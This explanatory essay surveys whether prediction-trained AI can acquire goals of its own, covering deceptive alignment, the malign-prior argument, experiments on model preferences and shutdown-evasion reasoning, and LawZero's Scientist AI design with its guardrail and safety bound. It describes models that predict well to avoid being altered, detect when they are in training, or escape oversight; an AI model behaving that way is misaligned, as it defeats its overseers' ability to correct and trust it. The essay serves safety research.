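A model trained only to predict can end up imitating an author that has goals, as an example with invented numbers shows. A user types the title of a paper that proves a famous conjecture. Before taking the proof into account, the model gives a 99.9% chance that a human wrote the paper and a 0.1% chance that an advanced AI with hidden aims did. Suppose that a human would manage such a proof once in 10,000 attempts, and the AI half the time. Multiplying these probabilities gives 0.999 × 0.0001, or about 0.0001, for the human and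 0.001 × 0.5 = 0.0005 for the AI. The model should then be about 83% confident that the AI wrote the paper, and should continue it as that AI would, including anything the AI would have hidden in it. The model still has no goal of its own, and predicting better would only make its imitation more faithful.

### A search inside the network

Hubinger and a different group of colleagues had earlier described how a network might acquire a target of its own. In *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), they called this mesa-optimisation. Applied to a text predictor, the argument runs as follows:

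1. Training searches through possible settings of the network's internal numbers and keeps those that reduce prediction error.
2. Some texts are hard to predict without a search. To predict a grandmaster's next move, a network might consider several moves, work out the replies and compare the results. A short search procedure covers far more positions than a memorised list.
3. A search needs a target, so that it can rank what it finds. Training grades only the final prediction, so it cannot distinguish between two targets that produce the same predictions on the training texts.
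4. When people later use the network on other material, the target it happened to acquire may lead to different outputs from the ones they wanted.
5. In the worst case, the target concerns the world outside the text, and the network also represents the fact that it is in training. Accurate predictions would then serve the target, because training would alter a network that predicted badly. Hubinger and colleagues call this deceptive alignment.

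There is some evidence for the second step. Erik Jenner and colleagues (2024) studied the neural network in Leela Chess Zero, a chess program, with its separate search program switched off. In positions with one clearly best line of play, they could predict the best move two turns ahead from the network's internal activity with 92% accuracy. There is much less evidence for the steps near the end of the list.

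The best objection is that a search used for prediction needs a target only for as long as the prediction takes. The text supplies that target each time: the network looks for White's best move in one document, Black's best move in the next, and, in Victor's diary, a way to get the house. A network with a lasting aim would have to make all the same predictions and also repeatedly work out whether accuracy still served that aim. This extra work would not reduce its error on any training text, so training would not favor it and might well use the capacity for something that does reduce error. This makes deceptive alignment less likely in a pure predictor but doesn't rule it out, because training does not reliably remove everything that is useless.

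*Aren't AIs just predicting the next token?*, from the online supplement to a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, makes the stronger claim that training AIs for pure prediction would probably "eventually induce them to steer". It argues partly that a predictor of a complicated world would need internal parts that direct its attention to whatever is most relevant. Directing attention is a local aim, like choosing which calculation to finish, and doesn't involve ranking events in the world. It also points out that scientists often predict best by designing and running an experiment. But a model trained on a fixed archive can't run experiments, so training can't reward it for doing so.

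### Agents inside a hypothesis

Solomonoff's ideal predictor weighs every program that fits the data and favours the short ones. It has no network in which a search could develop, but in 2016 the AI researcher Paul Christiano argued that its predictions could still serve somebody's goals. Mark Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020) explains the argument in more detail.

A short program can simulate a whole universe if its laws are simple. Some of these universes would contain intelligent beings, and some of those beings might work out that people elsewhere use Solomonoff's predictor to make important decisions. They might also realise that one of the programs the predictor considers is "run this universe and read the symbols written in a certain place". For a long time, they could write symbols there that matched the data the predictor was going to see. At a decisive moment, they could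 instead write whatever would get the predictor's users to act as the beings wished.

*Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* describes a possible target. People feed the predictor data from a sensor and ask what a person in a sealed room will write after thinking for a year, so that they can use the answer without waiting. The beings would have reason to predict the sensor data correctly but give a wrong answer about the person's conclusions. Because all their earlier predictions would have been right, people could not detect them from the predictor's record.

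The weight of their program depends on its length. Suppose the true explanation needs 400 bits to specify the laws of our universe and another 400 to locate the sensor in it. The beings' laws also take 400 bits, but they write in a conspicuous place that takes only 50 bits to locate. They may have many predictors to influence, so it takes another 300 bits to single out ours. Their program is then 50 bits shorter than the true explanation and gets 2<sup>50</sup> times its weight, or about a million billion times. These numbers are invented, and if the beings' program were 50 bits longer instead, it would have almost no weight in comparison. The argument depends on which program is shorter, and nobody knows how to determine that.

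In *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025), Cole Wyeth explains that he has somewhat changed his mind about an objection he used to make. He had argued that if simple universes full of interfering beings really are so probable, then we too should take seriously the idea that we live in one, and the predictor would be making no mistake in following the evidence.

For systems that people could build, the more serious objection is that computing power is limited. Unlike the ideal predictor, a real one can give each hypothesis only part of its computing power. Beings inside one hypothesis would have to understand the whole predictor well enough to control it, while using less computing power than it does. In *am i confused about the malign universal prior argument*, the blogger nostalgebraist doubts that this makes sense. One participant in the discussion replies that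 methods of solving the same problem often differ enormously in efficiency, so the beings might find a shortcut, but concedes that they would need one.

A language model does a limited amount of computation for each token, so it can't simulate a universe to find out what its inhabitants would write. But it can represent the possibility that a clever author with hidden aims wrote the text it is given. For language models, the realistic version of Christiano's worry is therefore much like the case of the proof that an AI may have written.

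### How to test for a goal

A single output can't show whether the goal behind it is Victor's or the model's own, because either could produce the same sentence. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) propose a causal test and define agents as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions influenced the world differently. A rock that blocks a pipe is not an agent by this definition, because it would not change shape if somebody widened the pipe.

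Their main example is a mouse on ice that can head left or right. It ends up where it was heading 75% of the time and otherwise slips the other way. The cheese is on the right with probability 90%, and otherwise on the left. Heading right therefore leads to the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 70%. The table adds two changes an experimenter could make.

| | Chance of cheese, heading left | Chance of cheese, heading right |
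|---|---|---|
| Original set-up | 30% | 70% |
| Cheese on the left 90% of the time | 70% | 30% |
| Cheese back on the right, but the mouse slips 75% of the time | 70% | 30% |

A mouse that wants the cheese will start going left once it has learned about either change. A mouse that goes right out of habit will keep going right, even though both mice behaved identically at first.

Whether a system counts as an agent can depend on where the experimenter draws its boundary. If someone replaces a heater with a cooler, the thermostat still switches it on whenever the room is cold, so by this test the thermostat isn't an agent. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change, so the thermostat and its design process together count as an agent. Kenton and colleagues reason in the same way about reinforcement learning. The training process adapts to the effects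 of actions, but the finished network, whose internal numbers no longer change, generally doesn't.

The test also distinguishes training on an archive from selection by live results. Suppose predicting that a concert would sell out began to make it sell out. Training on old concerts would still produce the same model, but a website that kept whichever model predicted live concerts most accurately might keep a different one.

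A trained language model is harder to test because it can respond to new information in its input without retraining. If Victor's diary mentions that the aunt has moved to Leeds, the next steps the model writes for him will change. The test would then correctly detect an agent, but that agent would be Victor rather than the model. To find a goal of the model's own, an experimenter would have to look for a preference that appears in many unrelated texts and does not belong to any of their characters.

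Matt MacDermott and colleagues (2024) measure how strongly a system pursues a given target. Their score is how much better an observer can predict the system's choices by assuming that it pursues the target than by guessing at random. A mouse that always heads for the cheese would score the maximum of 1 bit per choice, one that does so 90% of the time would score 0.53, and one that wanders at random would score zero. But a mouse whose habit happens to lead it to the cheese would also score 1, so researchers also need experiments that move the cheese.

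*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) separates effort from ability by measuring how fully a model uses its capabilities towards a goal it is given. For example, if a model can compare the heights of blocks and stack them, researchers can estimate how tall a tower it should be able to build. A much shorter tower would suggest that the model was not fully pursuing the goal. A high score, though, would show only that the model pursues the goals people give it.

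### Comparing models before and after post-training

One experiment comes close to looking for a preference outside any character. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, gave Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message from a user who was about to toss a coin. On heads, the assistant would work out the chance of rolling a seven with two dice, and on tails it would write a program to poison a city's water supply as effectively as possible. The message stopped just before the result, and the model had to continue the user's text. It gave heads a probability of 88% and tails 1%.

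Marks and colleagues repeated this with 50 combinations of tasks that Claude had earlier tended to choose or avoid, swapping which task went with heads. The post-trained model consistently gave a higher probability to the result that led to the preferred task. The base model, which is the same network before post-training, usually gave each result about 50%.

So the base model forecast a coin toss, and post-training made the forecast worse by tilting it towards an outcome the assistant preferred. But the tilt may not reflect a preference about coins or tasks. Marks and colleagues also found that post-trained models are extremely reluctant to produce certain harmful text even outside a conversation, and a general reluctance to continue towards such text might produce the same tilt.

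Marks and colleagues think of an AI assistant as a character that the model learned to simulate in its original training, and which post-training then refined. They are unsure whether this accounts for everything an assistant does. On one view, the model has alien aims of its own and only plays the assistant. On the opposite view, the model has no aims of its own, even after post-training, and runs characters as an operating system runs programs. A third possibility is that post-training creates a simple mechanism for choosing characters. If developers rewarded a model for keeping users engaged, it might learn to switch to a livelier character when a user lost interest. Its outputs would then be directed at engagement, even though none of the characters had that goal.

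Without the usual conversation format, Claude Opus 4.6 continued "Please write me a poem about cats" as though it were a line in a programmer's notebook file, much as a base model might. This is some evidence against a hidden agent with strong aims. The coin experiment is weak evidence for one, because the preference there appeared in a user's message.

Asking base models directly what they would choose is less informative, because their answers depend heavily on the wording of the question. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) found that some prompts led base models to favour one position in the list, whatever the options were, so it averaged results over several prompts and both orders of the options. With most of the paper's prompts, the base models chose "A" between 40% and 60% of the time.

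Base models clearly do have knowledge of characters. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found patterns of internal activity that correspond to character traits in a model called OLMo-3 after only 0.22% of its training on text prediction. Adding these early patterns to the finished assistant's internal activity could still change how it behaved. Such a pattern shows that the model can represent a trait, as a novelist can, but not that the model has the trait itself.

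Post-training also seems to make models worse at representing the range of people. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) compared models' predictions with what people did in behavioural experiments. In almost every direct comparison, the base model predicted people's behaviour better than its post-trained version did. The average differences were small, but they are what one would expect if post-training narrows a mixture of authors towards one helpful character.

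In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained three base models further on survey questions that divide two groups of Americans. For political party, they used 200 questions on which most Democrats and most Republicans give different answers, and varied the share of Democratic answers in the training examples from 0 to 100%. Among the partisan answers given by the resulting versions of one base model, Llama 3.1 8B, the Democratic share ranged from 0 to 99%. The models usually exaggerated the imbalance in their examples on questions that training had covered, and leaned the same way, less strongly, on questions it had not covered.

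These leanings can be hard to remove. Further training on equal numbers of answers from both sides restored balance when the model learned by imitating them, but left the leaning almost unchanged when the method rewarded the model for favouring one answer over another. Smaller models trained on a partisan model's work on ordinary tasks also picked up its leanings, although their training contained no explicit opinion questions.

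A model can express an opinion on a survey without having a drive to avoid shutdown. In *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) looked for signs of such drives in OLMo-3-7B-Think, whose developers have released versions from many stages of its post-training. They gave 16 of these versions the same 76 tasks, which test for behaviour such as evading shutdown, copying itself or hiding what it is doing. Another AI model, GPT-4o, judged whether each response showed reasoning of this kind.

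| Stage | Share of responses with such reasoning |
|---|---|
| After imitating example answers | 25.0% |
| After training on pairs of better and worse answers | 38.2% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 200 | 46.1% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 800 | 22.4% |
| Final version | 11.8% |

The figures fell by three quarters from their peak, but they should have kept rising if rewarding results steadily produced a desire for self-preservation. The overall drop is statistically significant, although the paper's summary and results section give slightly different p-values. A second AI judge agreed with the first on only 55% of responses at step 200 and 88% at the end, so the height of the peak is very uncertain. Alparslan and colleagues cut off every response at 1,024 tokens, which could hide more self-preservation reasoning in the later versions if their reasoning is longer. They did not test the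 base model, so we can't tell from the experiment whether any of this reasoning was there before post-training.

*Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) fitted a psychological theory of risky choice to OLMo-3, from the same family of models, at successive stages of post-training. It found no systematic change in attitude to risk either, whether from the preference pairs or from the reinforcement learning that followed.

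### Do consistent choices amount to preferences?

The best-known evidence that language models have values of their own comes from *Utility Engineering* by Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025). They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They then asked 23 language models which event they would prefer in each of many pairs, presenting the options in both orders.

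To turn the answers into a utility function, they gave each outcome x an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), which allows for answers that vary. The chance that a model chooses x over y is then

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ converts a distance on the normal bell curve into a probability. If x is better by 1 on average and each variance is 0.5, for instance, the model should choose x about 84% of the time. The better this formula fits, the more the model's answers resemble those of someone with a single ranking.

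The fit improved as models grew. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples were circular, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A. Larger models also gave a gamble a value closer to the average value of its possible results. On open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. Some of the rankings were disturbing. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems have emerged in these models. They suggest that the text used in the original training is a major cause, because large models from different developers have similar values. But developers also use similar post-training, which could have the same effect.

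*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) also found few circular preferences among investments, with consistency scores from 0.957 to 1, but the models tended to choose by position when two options were nearly identical. Some of the models it calls "base" have had instruction training. *Beyond Mimicry* (2025) found that GPT-4o made consistent trade-offs in all six categories tested. The more advanced GPT-5 did so in only three, which concerned shutdown, deletion and limits on its capabilities, so more capable models aren't always more consistent.

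*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) reports that several rankings together predicted models' choices better than a single ranking did. The models compared jokes and lives, but they also answered factual questions about which population or radioactive half-life was larger. A model that reliably picks the larger of two populations will produce a consistent ranking that a utility function fits well, but that doesn't show that the model wants places to have more people. A good fit therefore can't distinguish a preference from a consistent judgment, or from a consistent prediction of what an assistant would answer.

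Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether the rankings motivate anything. They first repeated the procedure with seven post-trained models, and the fitted utilities correctly predicted 94% of choices left out of the fitting. Each model then wrote essays, grant proposals, reports on technical failures and translations for a supposed competition. It was told that if its entry won, a sponsor would fund a certain outcome, which was near either the top or the bottom of its own ranking. Three AI judges compared entries written for high-ranked and low-ranked outcomes without knowing which was which.

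Across 8,400 pairs, the work done for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the comparisons that did not end in a tie (95% confidence interval 48.7 to 53.6%). The models could do better, since work done after a plea for effort won 76.8% of the time. Work done when the prompt called the model "world-class" instead of "skilled" won 61.2% of the time.

The sponsor's promise did affect the models' work when the sponsor's cause was openly harmful. Work done for such a cause won only 40.5% of comparisons with work for a competition with no sponsor, even after Zhou and Ackerman removed outright refusals. This is some evidence against two replies open to a supporter of Mazeika and colleagues, that the models may not have treated the promise as real and that they may rank outcomes without having learned that effort helps bring them about. Post-training had probably taught the models to avoid helping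 openly harmful causes, but their own rankings of religions, countries, animals and policies made no measurable difference to how well they wrote.

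## How could a powerful predictor be trained to want nothing?

Language models today seem most likely to acquire goals by learning to imitate people who have them and then being rewarded for what their outputs lead to. LawZero's planned system, the Scientist AI, would be trained without either. Bengio announced LawZero on 3 June 2025, and Time's *The Most-Cited Computer Scientist Plans to Make AI More Trustworthy* described its aim as a system that understands and makes predictions about the world without being able to act independently.

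In their 2025 proposal, Bengio and colleagues divided the system into a world model and an inference machine. The world model would propose theories to explain a set of observations, and the inference machine would use those theories to estimate the probability of any answer to any question. In the short term, they planned to adapt an existing language model into a guardrail, a system that estimates the risk of harm from another AI's action before it goes ahead. Later they would train a new network from scratch, because one built on an existing language model might keep imitating people.

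The design had changed by July 2026, when Bengio and colleagues published their mathematical argument for its safety. A program first rewrites the training text to separate facts from claims. A neural network called the Predictor learns to estimate probabilities from the rewritten text, and another called the Explainer supplies it with hypotheses. A scaffold then controls which of the Predictor's answers are released.

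### Keeping facts apart from claims

LawZero calls the rewriting "contextualization". Direct measurements, the outputs of computer programs and proven theorems become factual statements. Everything else becomes a record that somebody said something, with the source and date attached. For example, the Flat Earth Society claims that the Earth is constantly accelerating upwards. This becomes a record that the claim appeared on the society's website in 2025, which is true even though the claim is false.

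Whenever the data contain a record of someone saying X, the Predictor must include "X is true" among the possible explanations. Whether X is true becomes a latent variable, which nobody observed and the Predictor has to estimate.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that one new pill in ten works. A manufacturer announces that its pill works, but it would say so in any case, so the probability stays at 10%. Then an independent hospital reports that the pill works. If hospitals report success for 80% of the pills that work and 5% of those that don't, the probability rises to

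(0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.05) = 64%.

This figure would stay the same if a thousand websites copied the manufacturer's announcement, but a base model trained on the copies would become more likely to continue "This pill" with "works". Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio for a podcast, describes the change in training as replacing the question "What would a human say next?" with "What is probably true?"

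The Predictor could still forecast what people will write. It could estimate the probability that the next word in the scheming clerk Victor's diary is "hide", for instance. But its answer would be a statement about Victor, whereas a base model's output is the next line of his diary. (Someone could still write a program that turned such forecasts back into a diary, or into actions.)

The method is most likely to work where the data contain many verified facts, as in chemistry. In history or politics, almost every record would be a claim, and the network might learn that "X is true" means something like "careful authors say X". The two meanings give the same answer to most questions, so the training data might not reveal the mistake. Bengio and colleagues reply that a single fact can explain many reports, measurements and contradictions at once, so a network that represents the fact itself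 can explain the data more simply. They present this as an assumption to be tested by experiment. For example, researchers could ask about the same claim in factual and reported form, or in several languages, and check whether the answers are consistent.

Contextualization does not settle moral questions. "Torture is wrong" goes into the data as something a person said, and the design does not guarantee convergence on moral truth. LawZero accepts that the Predictor could forecast whether an action would violate a moral principle without caring about the principle. If Parfit is right that agony gives everyone a reason to want to avoid it, the Predictor could predict agony without responding to that reason, and LawZero considers this indifference an advantage.

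### From hypotheses to a probability

The Predictor, written Q, takes a statement y and background information x, and returns a probability Q(y | x). In LawZero's example, the statement is that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030, and Q returns 0.05. Q keeps no memory from one question to the next.

Its training target is the Bayesian posterior, the probability that an ideal reasoner would reach after seeing all the data:

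P<sub>n</sub>(y | x) = P<sub>0</sub>(y | x, D<sub>n</sub>).

Here D<sub>n</sub> is the set of n training records, and P<sub>0</sub> is the prior, or what the reasoner assumes before seeing them. The prior covers a vast number of causal models and favours those with short descriptions, as Solomonoff's predictor does. Nobody can compute this posterior exactly, so the network has to approximate it. Its training loss J is zero only when Q agrees with P<sub>n</sub> on every question.

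The Explainer helps by breaking questions down. For example, it might break down the question "Will the bridge open by June?" by whether the contractor has enough steel. Suppose the Predictor puts the chance of enough steel at 70%, and the chance of opening on time at 90% with the steel and 20% without it. The overall chance of opening on time is then 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 69%. The system can try several breakdowns and average the results.

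Fornasiere and colleagues, who call the two components the generator and the estimator, argue that only the estimator has to be neutral. The generator may produce misleading or self-serving arguments as long as the estimator judges them impartially. This would hold exactly if the estimator's probabilities were perfectly consistent, because every way of breaking down a question would then give the same total. A real network will be somewhat inconsistent. If a breakdown by weather gave 55% for the bridge, an Explainer that always brought up steel could raise the answer to 69%. Training penalises such inconsistencies, which limits but doesn't eliminate a biased Explainer's influence on the answer.

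The 2026 argument must also address the possibility that the best explanation of the data involves a hidden schemer. Bengio and colleagues say that the Explainer should then mention the schemer, and that the Predictor would forecast the harm it was likely to do, which would make the guardrail more cautious. That answer is reasonable for a schemer in our own world, but it works less well against the beings in Christiano's argument. They live inside one of the predictor's hypotheses and write that hypothesis's forecasts, so they could forecast that no harm would occur.

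### Treating publication as an action

Since a published forecast can change what it forecasts, the design distinguishes the Predictor's estimate from the figure that the scaffold releases. Researchers write the released figure as Q̃(y | x) and mark its publication with Pearl's "do". The Predictor can then answer questions of the form

Q(y | x, do(Q̃(y | x) = q)),

meaning "how likely is y if the scaffold publishes q?" Publication can affect only later events. A published cancer forecast may change a patient's treatment, for example, but not her medical history.

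Developers could teach the Predictor how forecasts affect outcomes by setting up small situations where this happens and adding the results to its training data. They must prevent any training signal from passing back through the published forecast, because that would reward the Predictor for the effects of publishing it. The approach builds on the counterfactual oracle, which is rewarded only for answers that nobody reads. Fornasiere and colleagues say that ensuring the Predictor answers such hypothetical questions accurately is an open problem.

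The scaffold looks for a figure q that would still be correct after publication. If there is none, it can choose the figure that comes closest. If there are several, it needs a rule for choosing among them. In March 2026, Fornasiere and colleagues suggested a rule that ignores consequences, such as picking the least certain forecast. For the bank that has a 20% risk if customers stay calm and a 99% risk if they panic, this rule picks 20%, because it is closer to even odds. But if the risk were 1% with calm and 80% with panic, the rule would pick 80% and cause a run on the bank.

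The July version lets the scaffold choose the safer forecast. This adds a preference to the system, but that preference is in ordinary code that people can read and change, and it does not affect how the Predictor learns.

The scaffold also runs a guardrail, which compares the chance of harm if the system releases an answer with the chance if it withholds the answer. Both are measured in log-odds, ln[p/(1 − p)]. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether certain steps would produce a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55% chance that they would and a 30% chance that releasing this answer would lead to harm. If the chance of harm were 1% with the answer withheld, releasing the answer would raise the log-odds from −4.6 to −0.8. The system would withhold it if that increase exceeded a limit the designers had set. The rule treats withholding an answer as the safe option, which may be wrong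 when a doctor needs one in an emergency.

Developers can train a later Predictor on what happens after they publish a forecast, as long as they record it like any other observation. They must not reward the current Predictor for those results, or choose between versions by how accurate their published forecasts were. The website that kept whichever model best predicted concert sales would break this rule.

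### Relabelling the future

Bengio and colleagues express this neutrality in mathematics by asking whether a predictor would change if someone swapped equally likely futures. Imagine a list of every possible history of the world. A relabelling, written σ, exchanges histories with one another under two conditions: it leaves the past as it was, and it does not change the prior probability of any event. If y is an event, σy is the event that takes its place. A predictor is consequence-invariant if

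Q(σy | σx) = Q(y | x)

for every such relabelling and every question that the predictor can answer in both forms.

For a fair coin that someone will toss tomorrow, one relabelling swaps heads with tails, along with everything that follows from each, so a consequence-invariant predictor must give both the same probability, even if tails would lead to a disaster. The post-trained Claude model whose coin forecasts leaned towards the tasks it tended to choose would not meet this requirement.

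The ideal posterior always passes, and the proof is short:

1. By the definition of conditional probability, P<sub>n</sub>(σy | σx) is P<sub>0</sub>(σy and σx and D<sub>n</sub>) divided by P<sub>0</sub>(σx and D<sub>n</sub>).
2. The training records belong to the past, which σ leaves alone, so D<sub>n</sub> is the same as σD<sub>n</sub>. The fraction is therefore the prior probability of the relabelled event "y and x and D<sub>n</sub>", divided by that of the relabelled event "x and D<sub>n</sub>".
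3. Relabelling does not change prior probabilities, so the fraction equals P<sub>0</sub>(y and x and D<sub>n</sub>) divided by P<sub>0</sub>(x and D<sub>n</sub>).
4. That is P<sub>n</sub>(y | x).

A predictor can pass this test without being accurate, since one that answered 50% to every question would pass. The test also cannot detect a bias in the prior, because if the designers began by assuming that one outcome was more likely than another, no relabelling could simply swap the two.

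### A walk that follows the forecast

A simple example from the 2026 paper shows what the condition prevents. A marker starts at 0 on a number line and moves one step right or left at a time. Before each step, the system publishes a probability that the marker will move right. The true probability then becomes the published one, but it can't go below 25% or above 75%. Any forecast within those limits is correct once published, so accuracy gives the system no reason to choose one over another.

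A predictor could use this freedom to steer the marker to 10 by publishing 75% whenever the marker is below 10 and 25% whenever it is above. The marker would move towards 10 by an average of half a step per move and arrive after about twenty moves, and every forecast would have been correct.

Now reflect the future in a mirror, so that right becomes left and position 5 becomes position −5. In the calculation, this means flipping the random numbers that decide each step and replacing every published probability q with 1 − q. The reflection preserves the prior if the designers began by treating all possible published values as equally likely. A consequence-invariant predictor must then satisfy

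Q(right | position z) = 1 − Q(right | position −z).

Its figures for positions 5 and −5 must therefore add up to 100%, and its figure for position 0 must be 50%. The table shows the published chance of moving right under three strategies.

| Position | Steering to 10 | Steering to 0 | Pushing away from 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 75% | 75% | 25% |
| 0 | 75% | 50% | 50% |
| 5 | 75% | 25% | 75% |
| Passes? | No | Yes | Yes |

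The condition prevents the predictor from favouring 10 over −10. But Bengio and colleagues point out that a predictor can meet the condition and still keep the marker near the middle. A predictor that drives the marker outwards to either side also meets it. In a second example, the marker moves around a circle from a random starting point that nobody could have known during training. All positions on the circle are then interchangeable, so an invariant predictor can't steer towards any of them.

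Real events rarely have such exact mirror images. A bank's survival and its failure have different causes and effects, so swapping them would change much else about the world. The protection is strongest where there are many ways to swap an outcome for an equally likely alternative, and where people can describe both in words. Bengio and colleagues call this a critical caveat but do not analyse how much it limits the protection.

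A network with random settings will almost certainly fail the test, and a partly trained one may fail too, so the requirement applies to the training process instead. If training has a certain chance of turning predictor Q into predictor Q′, it must have the same chance of turning the relabelled σQ into σQ′. A loss function that gave extra credit whenever the marker finished on the right would violate this requirement, because it would score a predictor differently from its mirror image.

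Even-handed training does not guarantee a neutral predictor. If the starting networks are biased toward neither side, training is as likely to produce a predictor that steers to 10 as one that steers to −10, but it could still produce either. The paper calls the Predictor "disinterested" and says it "has no stake" in the outcomes its predictions bring about. It would be more exact to say that the training gives it no stake. A further argument is needed to show that it is unlikely to acquire one by accident.

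### The chance of training a dangerous predictor

That argument begins with a harmful event that the designers have specified, such as the system escaping human oversight. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor dangerous if using it, even with the guardrail, would raise the log-odds of that event by more than a chosen limit, compared with a system that never answered anything. They then sort predictors into bands by their training loss and define two quantities:

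- R<sub>shell</sub> is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, when the network's settings are still random.
- C<sub>bad</sub> is the largest factor by which training increases the share of dangerous predictors within any band.

The theorem says that, at every step of training,

chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ C<sub>bad</sub> × R<sub>shell</sub>.

In each band, the dangerous share during training is at most C<sub>bad</sub> times its starting value, and so at most C<sub>bad</sub> × R<sub>shell</sub>. The overall chance is an average of these shares, weighted by how often training lands in each band, so it is also at most C<sub>bad</sub> × R<sub>shell</sub>.

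Suppose that at most one predictor in a billion is dangerous in any band, and that training makes dangerous ones up to 1,000 times as common. Then the chance of ending up with a dangerous one is at most one in a million. If training made them a billion times as common, the bound would be 1, which rules nothing out. Nobody has measured either quantity, and the paper says that neither can be computed directly in practice. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) tells the public that the chance is "extremely small" under clearly stated conditions, and that claim depends almost entirely on those conditions.

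The case for a small R<sub>shell</sub> is that serious harm requires many errors that fit together. In the paper's example, the Predictor guards a mental-health chatbot. To harm 100 users, it would have to misjudge 100 dangerous messages for each user, or 10,000 in all. If 1% of predictors made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share making all of them would be 0.01<sup>10,000</sup>, or 10<sup>−20,000</sup>. Bengio and colleagues stress that the figure is illustrative and that their theorem does not assume independence.

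The example's weak point, however, is its assumption that the errors are independent. A single misconception, such as the belief that flattering a lonely person is harmless, could cause all 10,000 errors. If 1% of predictors had that misconception, the share of dangerous predictors would be close to 1%, however many messages were involved.

An appendix gives a geometric version of the argument. If predictors with the same loss have errors that point in random directions in a space of 1,000 dimensions, and only ten of those dimensions matter for a particular harm, then those ten contain 1% of the squared error on average. If the harm required them to contain 10%, the paper's formula implies that at most about 4 predictors in 10<sup>32</sup> would meet that requirement. But the errors of real networks are not spread evenly in all directions, and according to the appendix, the advantage could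 collapse if training barely penalises errors in the harmful directions.

R<sub>shell</sub> would also be hard to estimate. A trained predictor has a far lower loss than almost any network with random settings, so researchers could generate such networks for years without finding one in the relevant loss band. Bengio and colleagues suggest borrowing methods from statistical physics for sampling rare states, and training many predictors to search for dangerous ones in narrow loss bands. Finding many would refute the claim that dangerous predictors are rare, but the claim could still be false if the search found none.

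C<sub>bad</sub> may be small because training contains no signal pointing towards harm. Bengio and colleagues accept that training could still favour dangerous predictors by accident, for example if the internal searches that Hubinger's group warned about made predictions more accurate and also tended to produce lasting aims. They propose comparing predictors with similar losses to see whether anything that training responds to, such as the size of its updates, also distinguishes the dangerous ones. If it did, C<sub>bad</sub> could be large.

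Even if C<sub>bad</sub> is not small, the Predictor approaches the ideal posterior with enough computing power. Safety then depends on whether that posterior would be safe to use with a guardrail. The limit on each answer does not guarantee this, because small risks can accumulate. If 500 answers each add 0.01 to the log-odds of a disaster and the effects add up, its probability rises from 0.1% to 13%.

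Both results also judge danger by the posterior's own estimate of harm. If the training data contain no evidence that a chemical is toxic, even the ideal posterior will underestimate the danger, and a predictor that helps someone make the chemical will not count as dangerous. The theorem does not establish whether the data contain enough information about the relevant hazards.

### What the argument leaves unproved

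The 2026 paper specifies what the rewritten data should look like but gives no algorithm for producing them. Sorting a large part of the internet into measurements and claims would require a capable program, and any claim wrongly marked as a measurement would enter training as a fact. An attacker who could influence the rewriting might plant such errors.

Another gap is that the network could represent information that it can't express in statements. Researchers call the problem of getting a model to report such information "eliciting latent knowledge". The Explainer is supposed to help by making the system reason through readable statements, each with its own probability. But a hidden search could still use information that none of these statements express. Bengio and colleagues reply that such a search would have to produce many coordinated errors to do harm, and that predictors with this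 pattern of errors are rare. Their reply relies on the same unmeasured quantities as the theorem.

The guarantee covers one Predictor at a time. If ten banks used ten Predictors to forecast the same market, each published forecast could affect what the other nine should predict, and the paper leaves open whether the safety properties would still hold. It also excludes agents built on top of the Predictor and users who try to trick it. Someone must also define the harmful event, and according to the paper, a definition that could withstand strong optimisation would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself.

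### Could anyone build it in time?

Bengio told the 80,000 Hours podcast that making AI honest requires changing only the training objective and the way the data are processed. The 2026 paper argues that the Predictor could use the same kinds of network as current language models and, with the same data and computing power, retain the information needed to predict text, but it offers no experiment to confirm this. The two changes could also be expensive, because developers would have to rewrite the training data and train a new network from scratch, and each answer might require many further queries to the Predictor.

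Starting from an existing language model would be cheaper but would weaken the safety argument. The argument that dangerous predictors are rare assumes that training starts from a network with random settings, which has no coherent aims. A language model has already learned to imitate millions of people, including some who scheme, so dangerous predictors might be much more common among networks trained from one. The later guarantee would therefore not cover the guardrail that LawZero planned for the short term. Bengio and colleagues do suggest training an existing model on contextualized data as an experiment, to see whether it becomes more honest.

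A guardrail must also be at least as smart as the agent it monitors, Bengio said at LawZero's launch, according to TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*. LawZero began with $30 million and just over a dozen researchers. It planned to demonstrate the method on open-source models, then persuade donors, governments or AI companies to pay for training on the scale of the leading systems. Critics object that a Scientist AI may arrive too late to matter because the leading systems are improving so quickly and cost so much to match. The technology site BGR pointed out in 2025 that a Scientist AI would help only if companies such as OpenAI and Google chose to use it.

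By October 2026 LawZero had apparently not published any test of a Predictor trained in this way, and detailed independent reviews of the July argument were hard to find. LawZero's list of research includes an experiment on whether existing language models can recognise noise added to their internal activity. Developers sometimes add one kind of noise during training and another during use, so a model that could tell them apart might be able to detect when it was being trained, and could then behave well only during training. The experiment doesn't test whether contextualization separates truth from claims or whether dangerous predictors are rare.

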